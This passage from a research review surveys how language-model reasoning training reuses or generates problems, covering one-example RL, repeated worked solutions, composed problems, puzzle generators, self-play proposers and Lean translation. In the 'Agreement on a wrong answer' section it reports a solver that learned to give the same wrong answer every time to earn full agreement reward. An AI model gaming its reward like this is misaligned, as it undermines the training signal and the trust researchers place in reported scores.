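Reuse also reduces what a lab has to spend on problems. At the earlier estimate of $1,650 for a typical sound problem, 20,480 problems cost about $34 million, while 512,000 would cost about $845 million. Computing costs don't fall in the same way, because the model has to make new attempts each time a problem is used. Mechanize estimated that 64 long attempts at a task cost $480 in computing, which comes to $12,000 over 25 uses. A lab that reuses its tasks this heavily has even more reason to pay for good ones.

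### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) took reuse much further in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, filling every batch with 128 copies of the same problem. Training the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on their best single problem raised its score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6% and its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave scores of 73.6% and 35.9%.

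Another problem that worked well was to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The model could already do nearly all of it, and its errors were mostly in the last part, calculating the cube root of 2,048. Within 100 training steps it solved the problem almost every time, but its average benchmark score rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. By step 1,860, after about 238,000 uses of the problem, its reasoning on it had turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with correct working. It still answered new questions normally and scored 74% on MATH-500.

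The model could keep learning after it had solved the problem because the training included a term that rewards varied output, which led it to keep making an occasional wrong attempt. A lone wrong attempt in a group gets a large weight, so even rare mistakes affect learning. Without the term, the model improved little after about step 150.

The gains were much smaller on some other models. The table gives average scores on the six benchmarks, with the sail problem as the single problem.

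| Model | Before training | 1 problem | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | – | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | – | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 47.9% | 49.1% |

The last row is the most relevant to today's models, because that model had already learned to reason at length. Training it on one problem produced 59% of the gain from the full set, but its performance began to fall after about 100 steps. Training it on sixteen problems produced 90% of the gain and remained stable for longer.

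Much of the improvement came from learning to present an answer properly. When Wang and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for any answer the checker could read, right or wrong, its average rose from 17.6% to 29.2%, two-thirds of what it gained from the sail problem with the normal reward. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B could make most of its gain without training. Putting the sail problem and a model-written solution in the prompt raised its average from 22.4% to 37.4%, compared with 40.2% after training on the problem.

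Contamination may explain some of the rest, since Qwen2.5 models seem to have memorized many MATH-500 problems. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, so newer versions may be contaminated too.

In a follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on one school algebra problem, and it averaged 29.2% across mathematics, science, engineering and other subjects. Training on the roughly 8,000 problems in MATH gave 19.5%, and training on a selected set of 1,389 gave 25.0%. On mathematics alone, all three versions scored 37% to 38%. Before this training, the model averaged 6.4% across all subjects, so learning to answer in the expected form could again account for much of the gain.

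Li and colleagues got still better results from a problem written by a language model. The task is to find how many photons of violet light are needed to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. The answer key gives 2. But with the constants given in the problem, two photons supply about 598.5 kilojoules per mole and breaking the bonds takes 600, so the correct answer is 3. The answer key for the sail problem is also wrong (12.8 instead of 12.7), and correcting it made little difference to the results.

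A model probably can't learn much new mathematics or chemistry from one problem with a wrong answer, so these experiments more likely show that a few problems are enough to bring out abilities a model already has. That is useful for a model fresh from pretraining, but frontier labs did this step long ago. Wang and colleagues say their results don't make larger problem sets useless, and that training on one problem saves no computing.

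### Repeating worked solutions

Repetition can work even better in supervised training, where a model learns to imitate written solutions. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on worked solutions, most of them thousands of words long, and kept the number of updates fixed at 51,200. Olmo3-7B averaged 39% on three hard benchmarks after seeing 1,600 solutions 32 times each, compared with 17% after seeing 51,200 solutions once each.

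The advantage levelled off once the model could predict almost every word of its training solutions. Further training hurt the smallest model tested, Qwen3-4B, whose average score peaked at 29.1% after eight passes and fell to 12.4% after 128.

Problems for reinforcement learning may not be as reusable. In supervised training, a solution shows the model what to write at every step, even if the model couldn't have solved the problem itself. In RLVR, the model only gets scores for its own attempts, and it learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts get the same score. Some of the supervised gain also came from the model learning to finish its answers. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers after one pass through the large set, compared with 89% after 32 passes through the small one.

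Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, and sometimes better.

More data still helped when the solutions came from a good teacher. With solutions from Qwen3-8B, raising the number of updates from 6,400 to 25,600 increased the best share of benchmark problems solved at least once from 55.0% to 66.6%. The best result with 25,600 updates used 1,600 solutions instead of 400. In pretraining, the usual advice is to stop at about four passes over the data, though Zuo, Zeng and colleagues went well beyond that with a very small model by spacing out the repeats (*Train Smarter, Not Longer*, 2026).

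### Longer runs and larger models

The 25-times result has three main weaknesses. The largest model had 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024. Some of the "fresh" problems may already have been in the Qwen models' pretraining data. If so, the runs without reuse were repeating problems too, which would make repetition look better than it is. Finally, Tan and colleagues tested reuse only on Qwen2.5, although they confirmed their general scaling curves on Llama 3 models.

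The third weakness is that the gains barely transferred beyond mathematics. Scores on programming and science questions hardly changed, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A lab therefore can't make up for a shortage of programming tasks by reusing its mathematics problems.

Longer runs suggest that models keep improving when problems are reused a moderate number of times. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps on about 52,000 mathematics problems, using 100,000 GPU-hours. This would be about seven passes through the set at their standard batch of 48 problems, or about 17 at the largest batch size they tested, which was 2.5 times that size. Performance on 1,000 held-out problems kept improving along the curve they had predicted from the first half of the run.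 A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, also followed its predicted curve for 7,100 steps.

The curve has a ceiling, however:

share of the possible gain achieved = 1 / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the computing used so far, M is the amount needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, four times M gives 80% of the gain and eight times M gives 89%. Khatri and colleagues fitted each curve to one model and one set of training data. Their results therefore show that performance approaches a ceiling predictably over repeated passes, but they do not show whether more problems would have raised that ceiling.

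Repetition stopped helping far sooner in an experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), reported in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The model's score on MATH-500 stopped rising after the fifth pass, at around 72%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

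The extra passes also did some harm. On two harder benchmarks, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% after five passes to 70.6% after 20, while the average score for a single attempt barely changed, going from 37.3% to 37.7%. Chen and colleagues think the model was becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve while losing the variety of approaches it needed for harder ones. This loss matters to a lab that wants its next model to solve new kinds of problems, even if ordinary test scores look stable.

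This is consistent with the 25-times result. Tan and colleagues compared repeated problems with fresh ones of the same difficulty, while Chen and colleagues tested whether more passes over one set kept helping. Once a set has become too easy for a model, fresh problems of the same difficulty might not help either.

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that reused problems stop helping because they become too easy for the model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B already solved the MATH training problems in 82.6% of its attempts. More training on all 7,500 raised its average on five benchmarks only from 40.6% to 40.9%. Training on 2,147 new problems that it solved about half the time raised the average to 44.0%.

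A problem can therefore be useful far fewer times than it is used. Suppose that 10% of the problems still giving a signal become too easy on each pass. Over 25 passes, the average problem would be useful only about nine times. A lab that wanted 512,000 useful attempts would then need about 55,000 problems, instead of the 20,480 it would need if every problem stayed useful for all 25 passes.

### Getting more from problems that have become too easy

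Some teams refresh their problem set during a training run, which works only while they have harder problems in reserve. *SRPO* (2025) reports that in nearly half of its groups of attempts, every attempt got the same score, mostly because the model kept solving easier problems. The team rebuilt the set after each pass to favour problems that still gave a signal. In *Kimi-Dev* (2025), training on software bug fixes began with 1,200 problems that the model had solved at least once in 16 attempts, and every 100 steps the team added 500 that the current model had not solved.

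In choosing which problems to repeat, *Prompt replay* (2026) favoured those that the model solved about half the time. The model learned faster at first than with ordinary training, but heavy reuse made it level off sooner, and its final performance was about the same.

Another option is to change how much each problem counts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the update by the number of correct attempts instead of all attempts. On average, this gives a problem with a 1% pass rate close to 100 times the weight it has in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, if the model makes enough attempts. In a test with 50 passes over GSM8K, standard methods pushed most problems towards being always or never solved, while the new method left more of them solved only some of the time. The method gets more out of hard problems but does little for those the model always solves.

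*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reports that, as training continues, models become unable to solve some problems they had mastered, and proposes revisiting those problems. A lab that permanently discards a problem after one group of all-correct attempts could miss this forgetting.

Kim and colleagues made solved problems hard again. They find a rare failed attempt, cut it off partway and make the model continue from there. Suppose the question is how many two-digit numbers are divisible by 3 or 5, and a failed attempt begins by adding the 30 multiples of 3 to the 18 multiples of 5. The model then has to notice that this counts six numbers twice and correct the total to 42. The team chose each cutoff point so that the model would succeed about half the time.

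Training on 2,147 nearly solved problems altered in this way raised the small model's average from 40.6% to 44.5%, while training on the same problems unaltered raised it only to 40.7%. New problems of medium difficulty gave 44.0%, but the difference between that and 44.5% is too small to mean much. When the gains levelled off, the team collected new failures from the improved model and got further gains.

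The method has drawbacks. The team made 128 attempts at each of the 7,500 MATH problems, or 960,000 in all, and still found no failure on 2,455 of the problems. A model that solves a problem 99.9% of the time needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one failure, so the search takes more attempts as models improve. The trained model also became a little more likely to abandon reasoning that had started correctly. Combining the altered problems with the ones that were still hard gave only 42.3%, so a lab can't add altered problems to its existing set and expect the gains to combine.

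## Whether generated problems can replace human-written ones

The best generated problems now train small models at least as well as human-written ones do. But the methods for generating them still start from something people made, such as a few thousand example problems or the programs that produce puzzles. Systems that start with almost no human material improve quickly and then usually stall. The direct comparisons use models with at most 30 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading labs' models.

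Models can write questions easily, but establishing the right answers is hard. Methods for generating problems differ mainly in where those answers come from.

| Method | Where the correct answer comes from | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Combining existing problems | The original answer keys | The original problems |
| Puzzle programs | A program that makes or checks the puzzle | The programs |
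| Models that write new problems | Agreement among several attempts, or running code | Often example problems or reference texts |
| Translation into Lean | The proof checker | The informal problems |
| Tasks cut from existing work | Tests or proofs that came with the work | The work itself |

### Combining problems with known answers

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, join two problems so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. One of their examples starts with these two:

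- Add up the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. (The answer is 7.)
- Simplify 2((5p + 1) − 2p · 4) + (4 − 1 ÷ 3)(6p − 9). (The answer is 16p − 31.)

A language model calls the first answer X, replaces the 1 in "5p + 1" with Y, and adds the condition that Y is 6 less than X. Since X is 7, Y is 1, and the answer to the combined problem is still 16p − 31. Nobody has to solve anything new to get the answer key. The first half is also hard to skip, as only 0.43% of the attempts the team analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong value of X.

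A set of 12,000 problems allows about 144 million such ordered pairs. Xu and colleagues combined each of the 12,000 training problems in MATH with a few randomly chosen partners, which gave about 199,000 new problems. They then trained four models for the same number of updates on either the originals or the combined problems. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks.

| Model | 12,000 originals | 12,000 combined | 199,000 combined |
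|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1% | 30.3% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 33.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.5% | 40.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29.2% | 40.7% | 39.7% |

The largest model's gain of more than 10 points is probably misleading, because its score after training on the originals was well below that of the 14-billion-parameter model. The other models gained 2 to 4 points. Combined problems probably take longer to solve, so training on them may require somewhat more computation for the same number of updates.

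The link between the two problems is essential. When the team printed them one after the other without linking them, the 4-billion-parameter model scored only 24.8%. When the team gave the model the value of X, it scored 28.0%, about the same as with the original problems.

Four other ways of generating problems from existing ones did worse on the same model with the same number of problems. Three scored between 22.8% and 23.4%, below the 28.1% from the human-written originals, and the fourth scored 29.0%. A lab therefore can't assume that generated problems are as good as the ones they came from.

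Combining is most useful for problems that a model has nearly mastered. If a model solves each of two problems 95% of the time, it solves the pair about 90% of the time. The chance that all eight attempts succeed, which would make the problem useless for that training step, falls from 66% to 44%. But if the model solves each problem 99% of the time, a lab would have to chain 69 of them to lower the pass rate to one half. Even chains of three gave slightly worse results than pairs when the team trained on them alone. Training on single problems, then pairs, then chains of three did raise the score to 36.4%, helped by extra training.

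### Programs that make puzzles and check them

The 400 programs that Zeng and colleagues wrote for RLVE have two advantages over the model whose answers they check. The programs can run code, while the model has to reason without it. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding one. To make a Sudoku, for example, a program fills in a complete valid grid and blanks out some of the cells. It then accepts any answer that obeys the rules, so it doesn't need a solver or a stored solution.

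Each program moves to harder levels as the model improves and drops the easiest levels once the range becomes too wide. To test whether this helps, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on sorting and on multiplication with fixed ranges of difficulty. With only easy levels, the share of problems with both right and wrong attempts eventually fell to zero, and learning stopped. With levels up to 100, few problems were at a suitable difficulty, and the model learned less. The adjustable range kept the largest share of problems useful.

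No single fixed range of difficulty levels would suit all the programs. After 400 training steps on 256 programs, the hardest level models had reached varied from 0 to 12, depending on the program. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all of these but still gave worse results.

The team compared the puzzles with human-written problems from DeepMath-103K, the collection built mostly from forum questions. They started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on worked solutions but not yet with reinforcement learning. After the same number of steps, training on the puzzles gave an average score about 2 points higher than training on DeepMath-103K. Part of that lead came from programming and logic, which DeepMath-103K doesn't cover. But the model trained on the puzzles also scored higher on most of the mathematics tests and about the same on the AIME, even though none of the programs targeted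 those tests.

Zeng and colleagues argue that their programs were far cheaper to make than DeepMath-103K, though they put no price on their own work writing them. When they had leading models write the programs, the results were often ambiguous or had checkers that failed on unusual answers, and the models rarely found puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check.

### Models that write new problems

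MathSmith, the system by Zhan and colleagues that starts from encyclopedia concepts instead of existing problems, draws five concepts at random from a list of 11,000. A writer model with 8 billion parameters plans a problem in five steps, using at least two of nine ways to make it harder, such as adding irrelevant information or requiring the solver to reason backwards. A stronger model then makes five attempts at the problem. The part of the writer's reward that depends on those attempts is

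0.7 × (average length of the attempts ÷ maximum length) + 0.3 × (1 if more than half of them agree, otherwise 0)

A clear problem whose attempts run to half the maximum length receives a reward of 0.35 for length plus 0.3 for agreement, or 0.65 in total. A confusing problem on which the attempts never agree can receive the same reward if they run to 93% of the maximum. Even so, when the reward included agreement, about 95% of the finished problems were properly formatted and yielded a usable answer from the stronger model, compared with 85% when it did not. These percentages don't measure whether the answers were correct.

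The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on worked solutions to either 50,000 MathSmith problems or 50,000 NuminaMath problems. The same teacher model wrote both sets of solutions. Qwen3-8B's average score on three hard benchmarks rose from 65.4% to 71.8% with MathSmith and to 68.2% with NuminaMath. Most of the difference came from the AIME, where MathSmith's lead amounts to one extra problem solved in 2024 and two in 2025. On OlympiadBench, which has many more problems, MathSmith led by only 0.7 points, though its lead was larger with a second model, at 56.5% against 53.4%.

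Two things weaken this as evidence that generated problems can replace human-written ones. Nearly half of NuminaMath is itself machine-written. The models also imitated solutions instead of learning from their own attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how well the problems would work in RLVR, where a wrong answer key can reward a mistake.

In another group of systems, one model proposes problems and another solves them, and training improves both. R-Zero, a 2025 system, starts with two copies of the same model and no human-written problems. The solver earns a reward when its answer matches the most common answer among its attempts. The proposer's reward is

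1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for repeating itself, where p is the share of attempts that match the most common answer. The reward is 1 when half of them match and 0.2 when 90% do, so the proposer learns to write problems that the solver finds neither easy nor hopeless.

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a few human-written problems add. Their version, R-Few, shows the proposer up to five examples at a time and trains the solver on them. The examples come from WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions collected from the web. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks.

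| Training | Human-written problems | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few | About 2,300 | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few | About 11,600 | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3% | 56.0% |

Training without any human-written problems gave the smaller model about half the gain of training on the full set, and the larger model a little over 60%. With about 11,600 human-written problems, the larger model slightly outperformed General-Reasoner, which was trained on all 232,000. A different team built General-Reasoner, so the two models may have been trained with different amounts of computing.

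### Translation into Lean

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on problems that need no answer key, only a proof that Lean accepts:

1. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and the team trained a language model to do the same. They then added the model's own translations to its training examples whenever AlphaProof could prove that they were equivalent to an expert's.
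2. The model turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements, or roughly 80 versions of each.
3. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, choosing between the two at random, and Lean checked the result.
4. A scheduler gave priority to new statements and to those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time. It allowed a longer search after failures.

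Before the 2024 olympiad, the translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems with one attempt at each. A mistranslation can still be useful. For example, if the original problem is to prove that every prime greater than 2 is odd, and the translation leaves out "greater than 2", the new statement is false and AlphaProof can disprove it with the counterexample 2. The disproof is a correct result for a different problem, though a trivial one in this case.

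The translator was much worse at combinatorics, where it translated only a third of the problems correctly. AlphaProof also solved only 20% of past olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 76% in number theory. Poor translations may be part of the reason, but combinatorics is also awkward to express in Lean.

AlphaProof solved 27.9% of a held-out set of Putnam problems with only two minutes of search per problem on one of Google's chips, while the best earlier system in the comparison solved 5.3%. These systems differ in many ways, so the result doesn't isolate the value of the translated problems. But the team had only about 3,500 hand-translated problems for this stage of training, and it's hard to see how those alone could have been enough for a million training steps.

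Translation took about 100,000 chip-days, compared with 80,000 for the main training. That is 2.4 chip-hours for each original problem, or just under two chip-minutes for each Lean statement. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, translation costs about $5 per original problem, far less than the price of a new expert-written one.

This approach may be harder to extend to research mathematics. Tan says expert mathematicians took a month to translate just the statement of one key theorem for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a recent result.

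### Tasks cut from existing work

The bug-fixing tasks that labs take from code repositories come with fixes and tests that programmers wrote for other reasons. *Golden Goose* uses textbook passages in a similar way, except that a model has to write the wrong answer options.

Formal proofs offer the same opportunity. Tan built Dalek-Bench from a project to verify a cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses. It tests whether models can supply missing proofs. Models did poorly in early results, so work of this kind can still produce hard problems. But verified code is far scarcer than proved mathematics, and its supply can grow only as fast as people, or AI systems working alongside them, write more. The original fix or proof may also already be in a model's training data.

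### Endless problems of the same kind

A model trained on a million problems from one generator may still learn only one skill. Zeng and colleagues trained models on problems from 1, 4, 16 or 256 of their generator programs, then measured the models' accuracy on 50 other types of puzzle. Accuracy rose with the number of programs. Since a single program can already produce unlimited problems, the improvement must have come from having more types of problem.

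Proposer models also have trouble producing varied problems. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes two ways their problems can look more varied than they are. The proposer may avoid repeating itself within a batch but return to the same kinds of problem in later rounds. It may also change a problem's surface details while testing the same skill. For example, a question about two trains and one about two taps filling a bath might require the same reasoning.

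Adding material from another subject helps when generating problems. Xu and colleagues combined physics questions with mathematics problems, and a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the combined questions averaged 32.6%. Training on the mathematics and then the physics gave 29.5%, and training on a mixture of the two sets, with each question left as it was, gave 26.8%. A lab can therefore get more variety by combining existing subjects, but it needs material from each of them.

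### Agreement on a wrong answer

If a model makes the same mistake often enough, the most common answer is wrong. Suppose 30% of its attempts at a problem are correct, 40% share one mistake and the rest are wrong in different ways. A system that relies on agreement will reward the shared mistake and make it more common. R-Zero's reward may increase this risk, because it steers the proposer towards problems on which only about half the attempts agree.

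Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied when this ruins training. Their proposer wrote short Python programs, and the solver had to predict their output. Both roles used the same 4-billion-parameter model, which started at about 14% accuracy. A filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and printed the same output on two runs.

With the filter, accuracy rose to 71% when the reward depended on the program's real output and to 67% when it depended only on agreement. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every combination of rewards. Programs whose output changed from run to run filled the training set, so even checking against a real output gave a meaningless signal. Under the agreement reward, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the full reward.

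The filter did not need to catch every bad program. When Pu and colleagues let through 20% of the programs that should have failed, accuracy stayed at about 65%, but when they let through 40%, it fell to 0.4%. The average score on a wider mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level at that point, so a team that watched only the average would have missed the drop.

This suggests that agreement can work as a reward when every problem has one definite answer. For a Python problem, running the program shows whether there is one. Mathematics problems written in ordinary language have no equally simple test, so systems like R-Zero and MathSmith lack this safeguard.

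Agreement doesn't always get worse with repetition, though. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that the answers a model assigned to unlabelled problems became more accurate over three rounds of training. The system also used some problems with known answers, which probably kept the early rounds from going wrong.

### Problems harder than the author can solve

A system that accepts an answer when repeated attempts agree on it can't supply answers to problems much harder than its best model can solve, because attempts at harder problems stop agreeing. MathSmith avoids this limit by using a stronger teacher model. A leading lab may not have a stronger model to use, although it could give its own model more attempts or more time.

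The other methods don't have the same limit. A puzzle program can set a Sudoku that it can't solve, and Lean can check a proof submitted for a statement that nobody has yet proved. Combining two problems gives a harder one with a known answer. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) gives the proposer a different advantage. The proposer writes an optimisation problem together with a mathematical model and code that solves it, while the solver gets only the description in words and has to reconstruct the model and code.

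Generated problems can also help solve a specific hard problem. When a long search failed, AlphaProof trained on hundreds of thousands of variations of the problem, including simpler and more general versions. A 12-hour search on one chip solved 43.7% of past olympiad problems, excluding geometry. Training on variations raised this to 53.9% with about a hundred times as much computing, and to 58.3% with about a thousand times as much. The method takes much more computing, but it gets some use out of problems that would otherwise provide no training signal.

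### Whether adjustable difficulty keeps a model learning

In Go, self-play always supplies an opponent of the right strength. RLVE's adjustable levels, R-Zero's reward and AlphaProof's scheduler are all meant to match reasoning problems to the model's ability in the same way. They partly succeed, because each can keep giving the model problems it solves some of the time. But making a sorting problem harder only lengthens the list, and doesn't present the model with new strategies as an improving Go opponent would.

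Proposer models could in principle invent new kinds of problem, but most seem to stop producing new ones. *SPADE* (2026) notes that R-Zero levels off after a few rounds. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that several such systems improve rapidly at first, then collapse as the proposer drifts towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which applied the method to models that search for information, found little or no improvement after the early rounds.

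In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, training stalled even though nothing went wrong with the answers. The solver improved quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was supplying new problems, then more slowly by reusing old ones. It stopped improving after about 440 steps. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs qualified for training, mainly because so few were at the right difficulty. The researchers suggest periodically adding tasks from outside.

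There is at least one exception. *MM-Zero* (2026), a system for questions about images, was still improving in its fifth round. Five rounds is not many, and an 8-billion-parameter model may have had more left to learn.

### How much human material is enough

Xu and colleagues made one set of combined problems from 1,000 of MATH's 12,000 problems. Training on it gave an average of 28.0%, compared with 28.1% from all 12,000 originals. R-Few needed about 11,600 human-written problems to match a set twenty times as large. At the earlier estimate of $1,650 for a sound expert-written problem, 1,000 would cost $1.65 million and 11,600 about $19 million, and a large lab could afford either.

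People can also contribute in other ways. Zeng and colleagues adapted many of their puzzle programs from programming contests. *SPADE* describes PasoDoble, a system that kept improving beyond R-Zero's plateau by basing its problems on a store of knowledge from pretraining text. *CompassPlay* (2026) can use a set of reference problems to guide the proposer, rewarding it when training on a new problem would change the solver in much the same direction as training on the reference problems.

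AlphaProof used far more human-written material, about 1 million problems, but the problems didn't need answers, and their translations didn't have to be correct. Even a collection that large can run low. By the end of its main training, AlphaProof had proved or disproved all but a fraction of the 80 million statements translated from them.

For a frontier lab, the difficulty of the human examples may matter more than their number. Most of the 12,000 problems in MATH would be trivial for a leading model, and combining a few at a time would not change that. A few hundred very hard problems, expanded with a method like MagicBeanStalk, would probably be more useful.

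DeepSeek and Reflection AI already train on generated tasks, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash relies on them heavily. But neither lab has shown how the same model would have performed if trained on human-written tasks with the same amount of compute, so the controlled evidence still comes from much smaller models.
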